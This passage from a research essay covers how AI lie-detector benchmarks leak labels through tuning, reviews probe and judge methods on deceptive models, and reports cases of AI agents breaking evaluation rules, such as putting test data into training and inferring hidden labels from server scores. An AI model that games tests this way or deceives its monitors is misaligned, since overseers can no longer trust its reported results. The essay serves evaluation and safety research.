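| Soft trigger | The model has learned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly after a cue, such as a male first name or a formal greeting | A wrong answer after the cue |
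| Gender secret | The model has learned to assume the user's gender and keep quiet about it | A denial that it knows the gender, when other answers reveal that it does |

The last two datasets depend on planted behaviour, so their labels are harder to trust. Cooney and colleagues couldn't rule out that the soft-trigger models had only learned a reflex. They also gave the male version of the gender-secret model new tasks in which the user's gender mattered, such as translating into a language with gendered verbs, and it assumed a male user 49% of the time. This result leaves open whether the model "knows" the gender whenever it denies knowing it, though even a model with a firm belief wouldn't show it in every answer.

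Kretschmar and colleagues tested two existing families of lie detector, both trained mostly on lies that a prompt had asked for. One family consists of probes. The other detects lies from a telltale pattern in the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after a suspected lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, both families performed close to chance in many settings.

### Four permissions to learn from lies

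A rule can let a detector learn from labelled lies in the test scenario, labelled lies from other scenarios, lies that a user could produce by asking for them, or no lies at all. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built probes that seem to fit three of these permissions:

| What the detector may learn from | Who could obtain it | The matching probe |
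|---|---|---|
| Labelled lies from the test scenario | The benchmark's builder | None |
| Labelled lies from other scenarios | Anyone who has a published benchmark | Trained on stories in which a character has a reason to lie or to be honest |
| Instructed lies | Anyone who can run the model | Trained on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest |
| No lies | Anyone with white-box access | Built from the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" |

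A probe can score much higher when it is trained on labels from the test scenario. Moustafa and colleagues asked Mistral after each answer whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and recorded the activations at that point. A probe trained on other lies had an average AUROC of 0.41 across four Liars' Bench datasets and two layers of the model. When they trained a new probe on half of each test dataset, with its labels, and tested it on the other half, the average was 0.93. Both probes used the same kind of activations, so the difference came from the labels. The 0.93 is useful as a ceiling, but nobody should present it as the score of a working detector.

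Labelled lies from other scenarios help less, and how much they help depends on the scenarios. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma models to recognise half of their types of lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. Training on one kind of pretended inability helped to detect another, deliberately bad chess play, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A rule that allows "other scenarios" should list them, because otherwise a team could choose one that is nearly identical to the test.

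Labels from instructed lies don't always identify lies, though they seem easy to permit because any user can tell a model to lie. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructed pairs, the same statement follows an instruction to be honest or one to be dishonest, so the label records the instruction even if the statement isn't a lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes this as a limitation of every dataset built from such contrasts, because a probe can learn any difference in style that the two prompts cause.

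In persona experiments by von Klinski and colleagues, the instructed-pairs probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 when the honest answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt. Its AUROC fell to 0.44 when both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt, so the probe had apparently been detecting the prompt. A better comparison uses lies and honest answers that follow the same instruction. EleutherAI did this for its one activation probe, comparing cases where a model lied as instructed with cases where it was told to lie but stayed honest.

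A score that combines instructed and spontaneous lies can hide the same weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models. The detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that followed an added instruction but between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies without one, and these lower scores are the relevant ones for anyone concerned about spontaneous lying.

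Labels can enter a method after training, as they did with the probe built without any lies. The natural way to read this probe is to treat activations resembling the answer "yes" to "Are you being deceptive?" as signs of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the opposite direction because it had worked better in their experiments, and finding that out required labelled lies. The choice didn't carry over well to the role-play lies of von Klinski and colleagues, where the reversed probe scored 0.20 and the natural direction would have scored 0.80.

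Von Klinski and colleagues also used labels to choose the layers. Based on the probes' training data, they would have chosen layer 4 for the instructed-pairs probe and layer 5 for the probe built without lies. They instead chose layers 22 and 36, which worked best on a set of labelled role-play lies, and they note that the original researchers followed the same procedure. Both probes therefore belong under "labelled lies from other scenarios", or under "labelled lies from the test scenario" if the final test also consists of role-play. A permission should cover every choice that affects the scores, including the direction and the layer.

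The rule should also cover how the cut-off is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Ordinary answers are a fair basis for a cut-off because every user has plenty of them. But Cooney and colleagues found that the released code calculated the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens (word fragments) instead of each answer's average score. After they corrected this, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. No labels had leaked, but a rule specifying how to set the cut-off would have made the mistake easier to notice.

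### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. Cadenza Labs led it together with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study large models without their own hardware. The organisers wanted to know how much white-box access adds to black-box methods, so they ran a separate leaderboard for each. EleutherAI, which competed in both, describes these rules:

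- Black-box detectors could read a conversation and put further questions to the suspect model. White-box detectors could also use its activations and the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- Every detector could consult a trusted judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The suspect models were at least three times as large, with 27 to 120 billion parameters.
- Detectors had no access to the internet or other outside services during scoring.
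- A detector had 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 conversations.
- The organisers supplied labelled lies for development and kept the final test data hidden.

Detector teams could learn from labelled lies, but not from the final scenarios. Nine independent teams produced the datasets, according to Cadenza Labs' announcement of the contest, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). Each could earn up to $25,000, plus computing costs, for inventing lies that were hard to detect, and had to keep its data private until the contest ended. This is a good way to stop detector developers from preparing for a particular lie, because even the people who wrote the detector rules hadn't invented all the lies. The development data was narrower. Nearly all of EleutherAI's examples from it are false statements of fact, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta.

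In the first week, a team called yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in the black-box track, where EleutherAI had 0.71. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears.) The entry also beat every white-box entry that week, but it was disqualified for using a stronger judge than the rules permitted. EleutherAI's black-box detector finished the month at 0.83, although by then the ranking had switched to AUROC and EleutherAI was no longer aiming for balanced accuracy.

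EleutherAI had seen the score on the leaderboard before the entry was disqualified and, encouraged by it, concentrated on black-box methods. Rivals can thus learn what is possible from a forbidden entry, which is a reason to check the judge before publishing a result.

For most of the contest, teams saw scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The organisers' simplest black-box baseline, which just asks the judge, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on Iris and 0.56 on Notus, so Iris left almost no room for improvement. EleutherAI's final black-box detector reached 0.97 on Iris and 0.88 on Notus. Nearly all of its advantage came from Notus, which the overall average of 0.93 doesn't show.

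EleutherAI led both leaderboards for most of the month. On the last day SAIN Groningen overtook it, with about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. These were validation scores, and teams could submit a new detector every half hour, so the leaders had many chances to adjust their detectors to the two validation sets. The organisers had not yet announced the final placements on the hidden data when EleutherAI published its account.

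The scores are weak evidence of how much white-box access is worth. EleutherAI's white-box detector, which scored 0.02 better than its black-box one, was the same detector with two signals added. One was the suspect model's preference between yes and no when asked whether the reply was honest. The other was the activation probe, which the team used only when the suspect had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. EleutherAI suspects that most other strong white-box entries were also largely black-box. To isolate the value of white-box access, the organisers would have to score the added signals on their own.

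### Probes that reverse on unfamiliar lies

EleutherAI had good reason to use its probe sparingly. It trained more than ten probes, mostly on the organisers' development data, and repeatedly found that probes that did well on that data fell towards chance or below it on the leaderboard. To study this, the team used a test battery it had built during the contest, with 6,168 conversations from 28 sources. The conversations include factual lies, secret-keeping, deliberate underperformance and agents that conceal what they did. Each of the five probes it tested on the battery reliably gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one dataset.

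The same effect appears on Liars' Bench. Moustafa and colleagues' standard probe, trained on direct lies, scored 0.13 to 0.14 when Mistral denied having hazardous knowledge. Liars' Bench had reported 0.12 for a different probe on Llama.

Flipping the scores of a probe that performs below chance uses the test labels, just as choosing the direction of a label-free probe does, and the gain can be large. Moustafa and colleagues' probe on the deeper of their two layers scored 0.84, 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13 on four datasets, an average of 0.46. Flipping its scores on the two datasets below chance would raise the average to 0.74. A rule should therefore require developers to fix the direction once, before they see any test scores.

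One possible cause is that probes learn whether an answer follows an instruction. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues asked models questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. Every earlier probe scored below chance, except the one whose direction Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reversed.

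The same researchers trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt demanded a wrong answer. The probe had a perfect AUROC on the bracket test and on two similar tests of other distractions. They rightly call this unsurprising, because they designed its training data to remove these distractions. Its score of 0.98 on answers that share a persona prompt is more informative, although that test contains two of the same distractions. Now that von Klinski and colleagues have published the distractions, any developer may reasonably train against them. The probe still needs a test with distractions that its developers didn't know about.

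### Whether the judge may use what it knows

EleutherAI's black-box detector relies heavily on the judge's own knowledge. It works in three steps:

1. It hides the suspect model's last reply and has the judge answer the user's question.
2. It has the judge rewrite the reply as a plain list of factual claims, without evaluating them.
3. It asks the judge whether the reply is honest or deceptive, twice, with the two options in opposite order.

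In the third step, the judge is instructed to count a reply as deceptive if it contains any confident false claim. EleutherAI itself asks to what extent this is lie detection.

The judge passes the test for privileged information because anyone can download Qwen 3.5 9B, so a real user would have all the information it contains. A company checking a powerful new model might well have only a weaker model that it trusts. Fact-checking is also a sensible way to look for lies about facts, and it would be odd to make a detector ignore an obvious falsehood.

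The way builders select questions can make fact-checking look like lie detection. For their own test of instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so a false answer to one of these questions is very probably a lie. In ordinary use, many false answers are honest mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 50 are lies and 150 are mistakes. A perfect fact-checker would flag all 200 as lies, and only a quarter of those flags would be correct. Builders can distinguish fact-checking from lie detection by including questions that the model consistently gets wrong and labelling its usual wrong answer as honest.

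A judge's own knowledge can help it detect lies even when the reply contains no answer to check. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. It paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is false for the questions Gemma can answer and true for the others, but its wording is no help in telling which. Three judge models still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question did better, at about 0.82. Among questions with the same result on that check, judge performance was indistinguishable from chance. The judges apparently used their own ability to answer a question as a guide to whether Gemma could.

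This assumption works because language models learn from much of the same text. It fails when the suspect model knows more than the judge, which is when a lie detector would be most valuable. If a more capable model falsely denies knowing how to make a dangerous compound, a judge that doesn't know how to make it will tend to believe the denial. Roger and colleagues excluded chat models from their measurement-tampering benchmark for a similar reason.

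Having the suspect model judge itself would close the gap in knowledge between judge and suspect. EleutherAI found that this worked very well when Qwen 3.5 27B judged its own conversations as if they were another model's, but not with the Gemma and Nemotron models. Hopkins and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 from a much larger Qwen model with simple prompts. Any user who can run the suspect model can try this. However, a model that lies strategically could also lie as a judge, and these tests didn't include a model that was trying to protect itself.

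It therefore seems right to allow a judge, provided the rule specifies the exact model and how teams may change it. SAIN's winning validation entry used a model fine-tuned by distillation, which usually means training one model to imitate another's outputs. If teams may distil a stronger model into the judge, the judge gains some of that model's knowledge, and a limit on the judge's size no longer limits the judge's knowledge.

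The organiser should also ask the unmodified judge every factual question in the test, without showing it the suspect's reply, and report separate AUROCs for the questions the judge gets right and those it gets wrong. A detector that scores 0.95 on the first group and 0.55 on the second is useful for checking a model with no more knowledge than the judge, but offers little protection against a model with more.

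## Rules for tuning a method and choosing among versions

Developers can keep every forbidden label out of a detector's training and still use those labels to decide which version to report. Suppose the colleague in the lantern example trains a probe on each of the model's 32 layers, scores them all against the record of which answers are lies, and reports the best one. None of the probes learned from the test labels, but the colleague could not have picked that layer without them. Someone who has just downloaded an unknown model would have to pick a layer another way and would probably end up with a worse detector.

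Labels can influence, in the same way, a probe's sign (which end of its scale means "lie"), the cut-off for calling an answer suspicious, when training stops, how a prompt is worded, and which technique is published. A rule that covers only training does not restrict these choices.

### How much a choice can add

Part of the gain from choosing with labels is luck. Take a test with 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and a useless detector that gives random scores. Its AUROC is 0.5 on average but varies from one test to the next, with a standard deviation of

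√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

where m is the number of lies and n the number of honest answers. Here that is √(201 / 120,000), or about 0.041.

If developers may reverse the detector after seeing the result, a score of 0.46 becomes 0.54 and no reported score falls below 0.5. Scores that follow a bell curve are on average about 0.80 standard deviations from the mean, so the reported AUROC averages 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.041 = 0.533. If developers instead try 32 independent settings and keep the best, the best score is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.585.

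| What the developers do | Average AUROC with 100 lies and 100 honest answers | With 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Report a useless detector as it is | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Choose its better sign | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| Choose the best of 32 useless settings | 0.585 | 0.527 |
| Choose the best of 32 useless settings, each with its better sign | 0.596 | 0.530 |
| Reverse a real detector that scores 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

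Scores from neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so picking the best of 32 real layers would inflate the score by chance less than picking the best of 32 independent settings. The choice of cut-off affects balanced accuracy but not AUROC. On the smaller test, using the labels to choose the cut-off raises a useless detector's balanced accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.542 on average.

The gain in the last row of the table comes from a real signal, not luck. A detector that scores 0.25 ranks the honest answer above the lie three times out of four, so reversing it gives 0.75 on a test of any size. The reversal uses one yes-or-no fact from the labels and adds 0.5 to the score, whereas picking one of 32 useless settings uses five such facts and adds 0.085. The number of facts a developer takes from the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much those facts raise the score.

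The usual advice in machine learning is to make choices on a validation set and compute the final score on separate test data. This removes the effect of luck, because a setting that won by chance will do no better than the others on new examples. But developers can still learn things from the validation labels that a user without those labels couldn't. If 100 labelled lies show them that their detector's output is reversed, the corrected detector will also do well on the next 100, but a user with no labelled lies would still be using the uncorrected version, which scores 0.25. A rule therefore has to say which labels the validation set may contain, as well as requiring a separate test set.

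Recent work in other fields shows that these effects are common. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, identifies selection as the dominant kind of leak. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of probes on models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one of 36 comparisons. In nine of the 36, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers chose it on the test data.

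*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, reports a still larger effect. A classifier based on 50 blood measurements reached an AUROC of 0.998 when the measurements were chosen using every patient's diagnosis, but 0.711 when they were chosen using only the training patients' diagnoses. Choosing the measurements that varied most, without using diagnoses, caused no inflation even when all patients were included. Using the training patients' diagnoses to choose measurements still helped, turning a classifier that had performed at chance into an informative one.

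### How selection became part of the method

Researchers in neighbouring fields reached similar conclusions before stress-test benchmarks for language models existed. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. On a standard set of photographed house numbers, many researchers trained with 1,000 labels but kept about 7,000 more for tuning, although anyone who had 8,000 labels in practice would train on most of them.

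A validation set of realistic size may be too small for choosing among methods. Oliver and colleagues used a standard bound, under which the chance that an error rate measured on n examples is off by p or more is at most 2 × exp(−2np²). By this bound, a developer needs about 18,400 examples to be 95% sure that the measured rate is off by less than one percentage point, and the methods they compared often differed by a point or less. Because the bound is cautious, they also tested the methods directly, and could not tell them apart with a validation set a tenth the size of the training set.

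They also gave the baseline, which used no unlabelled data, the same 1,000 rounds of tuning as each method. An earlier paper had reported that one technique cut the error on a set of small photographs from 34.85% to 12.36%. In their test, the same technique cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%. The two studies used different networks, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but a poorly tuned baseline can make a method look much better than it is.

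The same problem arises with prompts. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) gave models five worked examples of a task and tried up to 16 wordings for the prompt. Earlier researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the wording. When Perez and colleagues chose it using only the five, the chosen wording was 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best one, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. For most model sizes, it beat the average wording only about 56% of the time. They argued that a method tuned on extra labels should be compared with methods that train on the same total number of labels.

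The clearest statement of the general point comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. In domain generalisation, a method learns from several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and then faces a kind it has never seen. Because there are no labels for the unseen kind, developers can't tune on it in the ordinary way. Many papers had not explained how they chose their settings, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

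- **Training domains:** keep back some examples from each training domain and choose the settings that do best on them.
- **Leave one out:** hold back each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on the domains held back.
- **Oracle:** choose the settings that do best on labelled examples from the test domain.

One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue, because its relation to the correct answer changes between domains. A method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is supposed to ignore such clues. Its advantage over ordinary training depended almost entirely on how the researchers chose the settings:

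| How they chose the settings | Accuracy of ordinary training | Accuracy of IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training by 11.7 points with oracle selection but falls slightly behind it with training-domain selection. A paper that compared IRM's 70.2% under oracle selection with ordinary training's 52.0% under training-domain selection would report a misleading lead of 18.2 points. Averaged over all seven datasets, none of the eight more elaborate methods beat ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings.

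Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, and that the method's inventors should supply one. They didn't ban oracle selection, but asked researchers to label such results and limit access to the test domain. In their own oracle runs, they allowed 20 queries per method, one for each choice of settings, and did not use the test domain to decide when to stop training. They suggested adding random noise to each reported accuracy as an alternative to limiting queries.

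*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures leakage as accuracy with oracle selection minus accuracy with ordinary selection. On Colored MNIST the difference is 18.4 points for IRM and 6.5 for ordinary training, so IRM gained more from the forbidden labels. The paper also recommends using several test domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

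The question of when to stop training became an issue for AI safety in particular with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. When the gap between the models is large, the strong model often improves at first and then starts copying the weak model's mistakes. On a collection of language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap to the ceiling than training to the end. It also recovered 10 points more than stopping at the point of best agreement with the weak labels, which a real supervisor could do. Burns and colleagues said that stopping by the true labels "cheats" and isn't a valid method, and they used the weak labels to choose the stopping point for their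 main results on these tasks.

A method that depends less on when training stops has less need of the forbidden true labels. One technique rewards the strong model for confident answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. With this technique, when the gap between the weak and strong models was large, the advantage of choosing the stopping point with true labels fell from 15 points to about 5. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for the advice not to train too long on weak labels, but users still have to decide when to stop.

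The confidence technique sets its threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples counts as positive, which suits the benchmark because the researchers had balanced the classes. They disclosed this and advised estimating the proportion from the weak model's predictions when the data is unbalanced. The step usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. The truth-elicitation rule of Canavan and colleagues, which withholds the balance of the labels, would forbid the step.

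Burns and colleagues also scored their methods against the true labels many times while developing them. To limit overfitting, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks. This is a stronger safeguard than holding out a random share of the examples, because it can expose a design that works only on the smaller models or the tasks used in development.

### Two disclosed choices

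Roger and colleagues tuned their tampering detectors by how well the models predicted the measurements, which their rule lets a method see. They disclosed one use of the true labels for untrusted data, to choose which techniques to present in the main text.

When a paper reports mainly the techniques that worked on these datasets, readers learn which ones work there, and a user would not know that in advance. This favours the new techniques over the simple baselines, which would have appeared in the paper however badly they did. The appendix mentions some variants that failed. For example, training the whole model instead of only a probe made the paper's best technique worse on two datasets.

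The set of stories about an AI with a profit target is small enough for luck to matter. Its grading set has 675 examples, including about 88 fake positives (13%) and 108 real ones (16%). With those counts, a useless technique's AUROC would have a standard deviation of 0.042, almost the same as in the worked example. Trying several techniques could therefore produce a lead of a few hundredths on these stories, but it could not produce the score of 0.93 on the diamond programs.

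The choice is defensible in a paper that introduces a benchmark, where the aim is to show what is possible. Roger and colleagues also published the failures of the techniques they did present. But users can't tell from their results which technique to pick. In further tests on the diamond programs, the best choice depended on how common fakes were, which users would not know. The researchers therefore suggested using either a technique that works however common fakes are or a combination of techniques with different strengths.

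The scores that techniques are compared against need tuning too. The paper's ceiling for the diamond data comes from a probe trained on the true labels. That probe did better with a training step size 16 times larger than usual, but the paper lists the usual size for the diamond runs. The ceiling may therefore be too low, which would make the techniques look closer to the best possible score than they are.

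Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the sign of their unsupervised probes and the layer that all their probes read from. They chose the sign by AUROC, which they described as similar to what Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Burns, Ye and colleagues nevertheless presented contrast-consistent search (CCS) as "purely unsupervised".

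With this help, an unsupervised probe can never score below 0.5, whereas a prompt or a probe trained on easy labelled examples can, because its sign is fixed. The help therefore favours unsupervised probes in any close comparison. It does little to weaken the paper's finding that the methods fail on difficult data, because it could only have hidden failures. It also doesn't undermine the best result on the computer commands, because the probe that achieved it had learned its sign from easy examples and still beat the probes that got help.

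A few labels would often be enough to choose the sign legitimately. Suppose a probe scores 0.25, so it has a 75% chance of ranking a lie and an honest answer in the wrong order. If its developers have five pairs, each with one known lie and one known honest answer, the probe has about a 90% chance of misordering at least three of them. Those ten labels would therefore usually show that it needs reversing. A rule can allow them if users could get them. If nobody has ever caught the model in a lie, users may be unable to get even five known lies.

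Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on the original mathematics problems, before they added any distractions. This favours CCS over probes that might have done better at a different layer, and probes over prompts, which don't need a layer. The size of this advantage depends on the test. If the test uses computer commands or politicians' statements, labelled school mathematics is a public practice task that any user could use to choose a layer. But if it uses the modified mathematics problems, the labels belong to nearly the same questions as the test.

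The choice of layer may also exaggerate how much distractions harm CCS. The layer was chosen because it scored best on the original problems, and it may not be the best one for the modified problems. This could explain some of the fall in CCS's score, but probably not most of the large drop that the professor's opinion caused.

### Choosing with permitted information

Developers can often replace a forbidden label with something a user would have. Canavan and colleagues did so in one of their own methods, which combines many probes and uses easy labelled examples to decide how much each one counts. The weight of a probe is proportional to

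exp[(AUROC on the easy task − 0.5) / 0.1]

so a probe that scores 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5, and a probe that is the wrong way round gets almost none. This assumes that the sign is the same on easy and hard tasks. The assumption can be false, as it was for the probes that Roger and colleagues trained on the simple profit stories.

Another approach chooses settings without using labels. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train probes that estimate how unsure a model is when developers have only easy questions. Developers choose the settings that make the probe's predictions on those questions vary most, because a probe that is equally confident about everything is useless. In the paper's experiments, this variance correlated well with performance. High variance could mislead developers, though, if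 a probe reacts strongly to something irrelevant, such as the word "banana" in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, because its predictions would also vary a lot.

Developers can also set aside a whole domain for making choices. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this, and in some experiments uses a validation domain where the strength of a misleading clue falls between its strengths in the training and test domains. Such a domain is good for choosing settings, but building it requires knowing how the test will differ from the training data. The user of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know that, so developers should declare that they relied on this knowledge.

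When no permitted information settles a choice, developers should report the results for every option. For example, a developer who can't tell which layer to use might report a median AUROC of 0.71 over 32 layers, with a range from 0.48 to 0.84. If a probe's sign is unknown and it scores 0.75 one way round, it scores 0.25 the other way, so a user who has to guess gets 0.5 on average, which is no better than chance.

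### Clauses to add to a rule

The following clauses can extend any of the sample rules for particular benchmarks:

1. The limits on training data also apply to every choice that affects the score, including the sign, layer, cut-off, stopping time, prompt, random seed and technique. Developers must state what information they used for each choice.
2. Labels used for tuning count towards the number of labels a method may have.
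3. Developers must record all their choices before the organiser computes the first test score. If they change anything afterwards, they must report how many versions the organiser scored.
4. Baselines and ceilings get as many rounds of tuning as the method. A ceiling may use the true labels for its choices.
5. If permitted information cannot settle a choice, developers must report the median and the range over all reasonable options, not just the best result.
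6. A result that relied on forbidden labels for any choice must carry the label "oracle selection". Developers may present it as a ceiling or compare it with other results selected in the same way, but may not present it as the score of a working method.
7. The final test must include at least one model and one task that the developers never used for tuning.

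## Enforcing the rules when AI agents do the research

The clauses on tuning rely on developers to record their choices and report which labels they used. These developers are increasingly AI agents, which are language models that plan experiments, write the code and run it with little human help. A small team of agents can submit more than 100 versions of a method in two days. Nobody can question them about every choice, and they learn a little more about the test from each score. Organisers therefore have to build as much of the rule as they can into the computers the agents use.

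### Agents that knew the rule and broke it

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a public benchmark, such as a set of programming problems. Written rules banned training on the benchmark's test data and submitting somebody else's model. The agents' notes showed that they understood the ban on test data, but an AI judge still flagged five of them for using forbidden training data, 23 times in total.

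Some violations look like lapses. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data. More than four hours of failed attempts later, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the model's context. The model also often trained on test questions that a public website had filed under "train". Other violations look deliberate. Claude Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training data, in one case changing only the function names.

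Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways around a rule. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, so a good score did not require cheating.

People break contest rules too, as the disqualified team in Aletheia's Quest did. Agents make more attempts, which causes trouble even when nobody cheats. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated scoring on a fixed test set as a slow leak. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, limits this leak by showing live scores on one part of the test data and ranking entrants on another.

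### An experiment with the labels removed

The most detailed record of agents working under such restrictions comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, which Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. Both were Qwen models, the weak one with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one with 4 billion. The agents' score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on true labels.

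The researchers built three datasets of two-way choices. Each had one test split that resembled the training data and another that differed from it.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | How the shifted test split differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | It comes from two other preference benchmarks |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | It uses problems from a different source, a school competition |
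| Coding | Whether a program is correct | It uses harder problems from the same collection |

The researchers removed all the true labels, for both training and test data, from the agents' workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. Agents could do this as many times as they wanted. They also shared findings and code with each other. The researchers kept the important records outside the workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident.

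The agents searched for methods on the chat data. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The difference is too large to be luck, but 0.97 is the best of many attempts that the server scored on the same test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set.

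Some of the agents' choices were proper. One method, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, used contrast-consistent search. Canavan and colleagues had used true labels to choose the sign and the layer for this technique. The agents' method instead used the sign that agreed more often with the weak model's labels and the layer where the probe had the lowest training loss, which a user without true labels could also do.

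### How the agents got round the missing labels

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had little to do with weak-to-strong training. The researchers had not predicted these methods, and when they tried to patch the environment, the agents found others.

| What the agents did | Why it raised the score | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred test labels from scores | The score moved when a prediction changed, and the direction gave away the label | The restriction on labels |
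| Ran the programs they had to judge | Tests show whether a program works without help from either model | The purpose of the restriction |
| Tried many random seeds and kept the best | Some runs suit the test data by chance | The purpose only, since unlimited scoring was allowed |
| Used patterns in the datasets | The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right, and some models wrote correct programs more often than others | The purpose only |

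Inferring labels from scores is the clearest violation, because the agents recovered facts that the researchers had withheld. They worked out which test examples they were least sure of and found the labels of only those.

Running the programs is harder to classify. The agents made their own labels instead of obtaining the hidden ones, and a real programmer who wanted to know whether some code worked would also run it. The tactic is illegitimate only because the coding dataset represents work that people cannot check. A rule for such a dataset should therefore say that methods may not run the programs, since removing the labels doesn't imply that they can't.

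The set-up technically allowed picking seeds, but the agents took this further than a human team probably would. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used that model to train the next one, and repeated the process. Information from the test scores therefore shaped the training, even though no test label entered the workspace.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tactics only when the limit was very severe, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tactics. This makes sense for label inference, because an agent that asks only about its least certain examples needs few answers. A limit also doesn't prevent an agent from running code or noticing the most common answer, because neither depends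 on frequent scores. Nor does a small limit necessarily make agents use their submissions well. One programmer allowed a Claude model 20 submissions and told it that only a separate hidden test counted, but it still used the last 13 to try different random seeds for one algorithm.

On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the shifted test splits, so the splits did not expose these shortcuts. The researchers had changed the source or difficulty of the problems, but the most common answer can still be the right one in a competition problem, and a model that writes better programs than its rivals can still do so on harder tasks. A shifted split exposes only shortcuts that depend on what the builder changed. The researchers had already removed some patterns, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, but they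 could remove only the patterns they had thought of.

### New datasets and a production model

Because of these shortcuts, Wen and colleagues used mathematics and coding only to test two methods that the agents had found on the chat data. They allowed themselves to tune the settings for each new dataset, but not to add or remove any part of a method.

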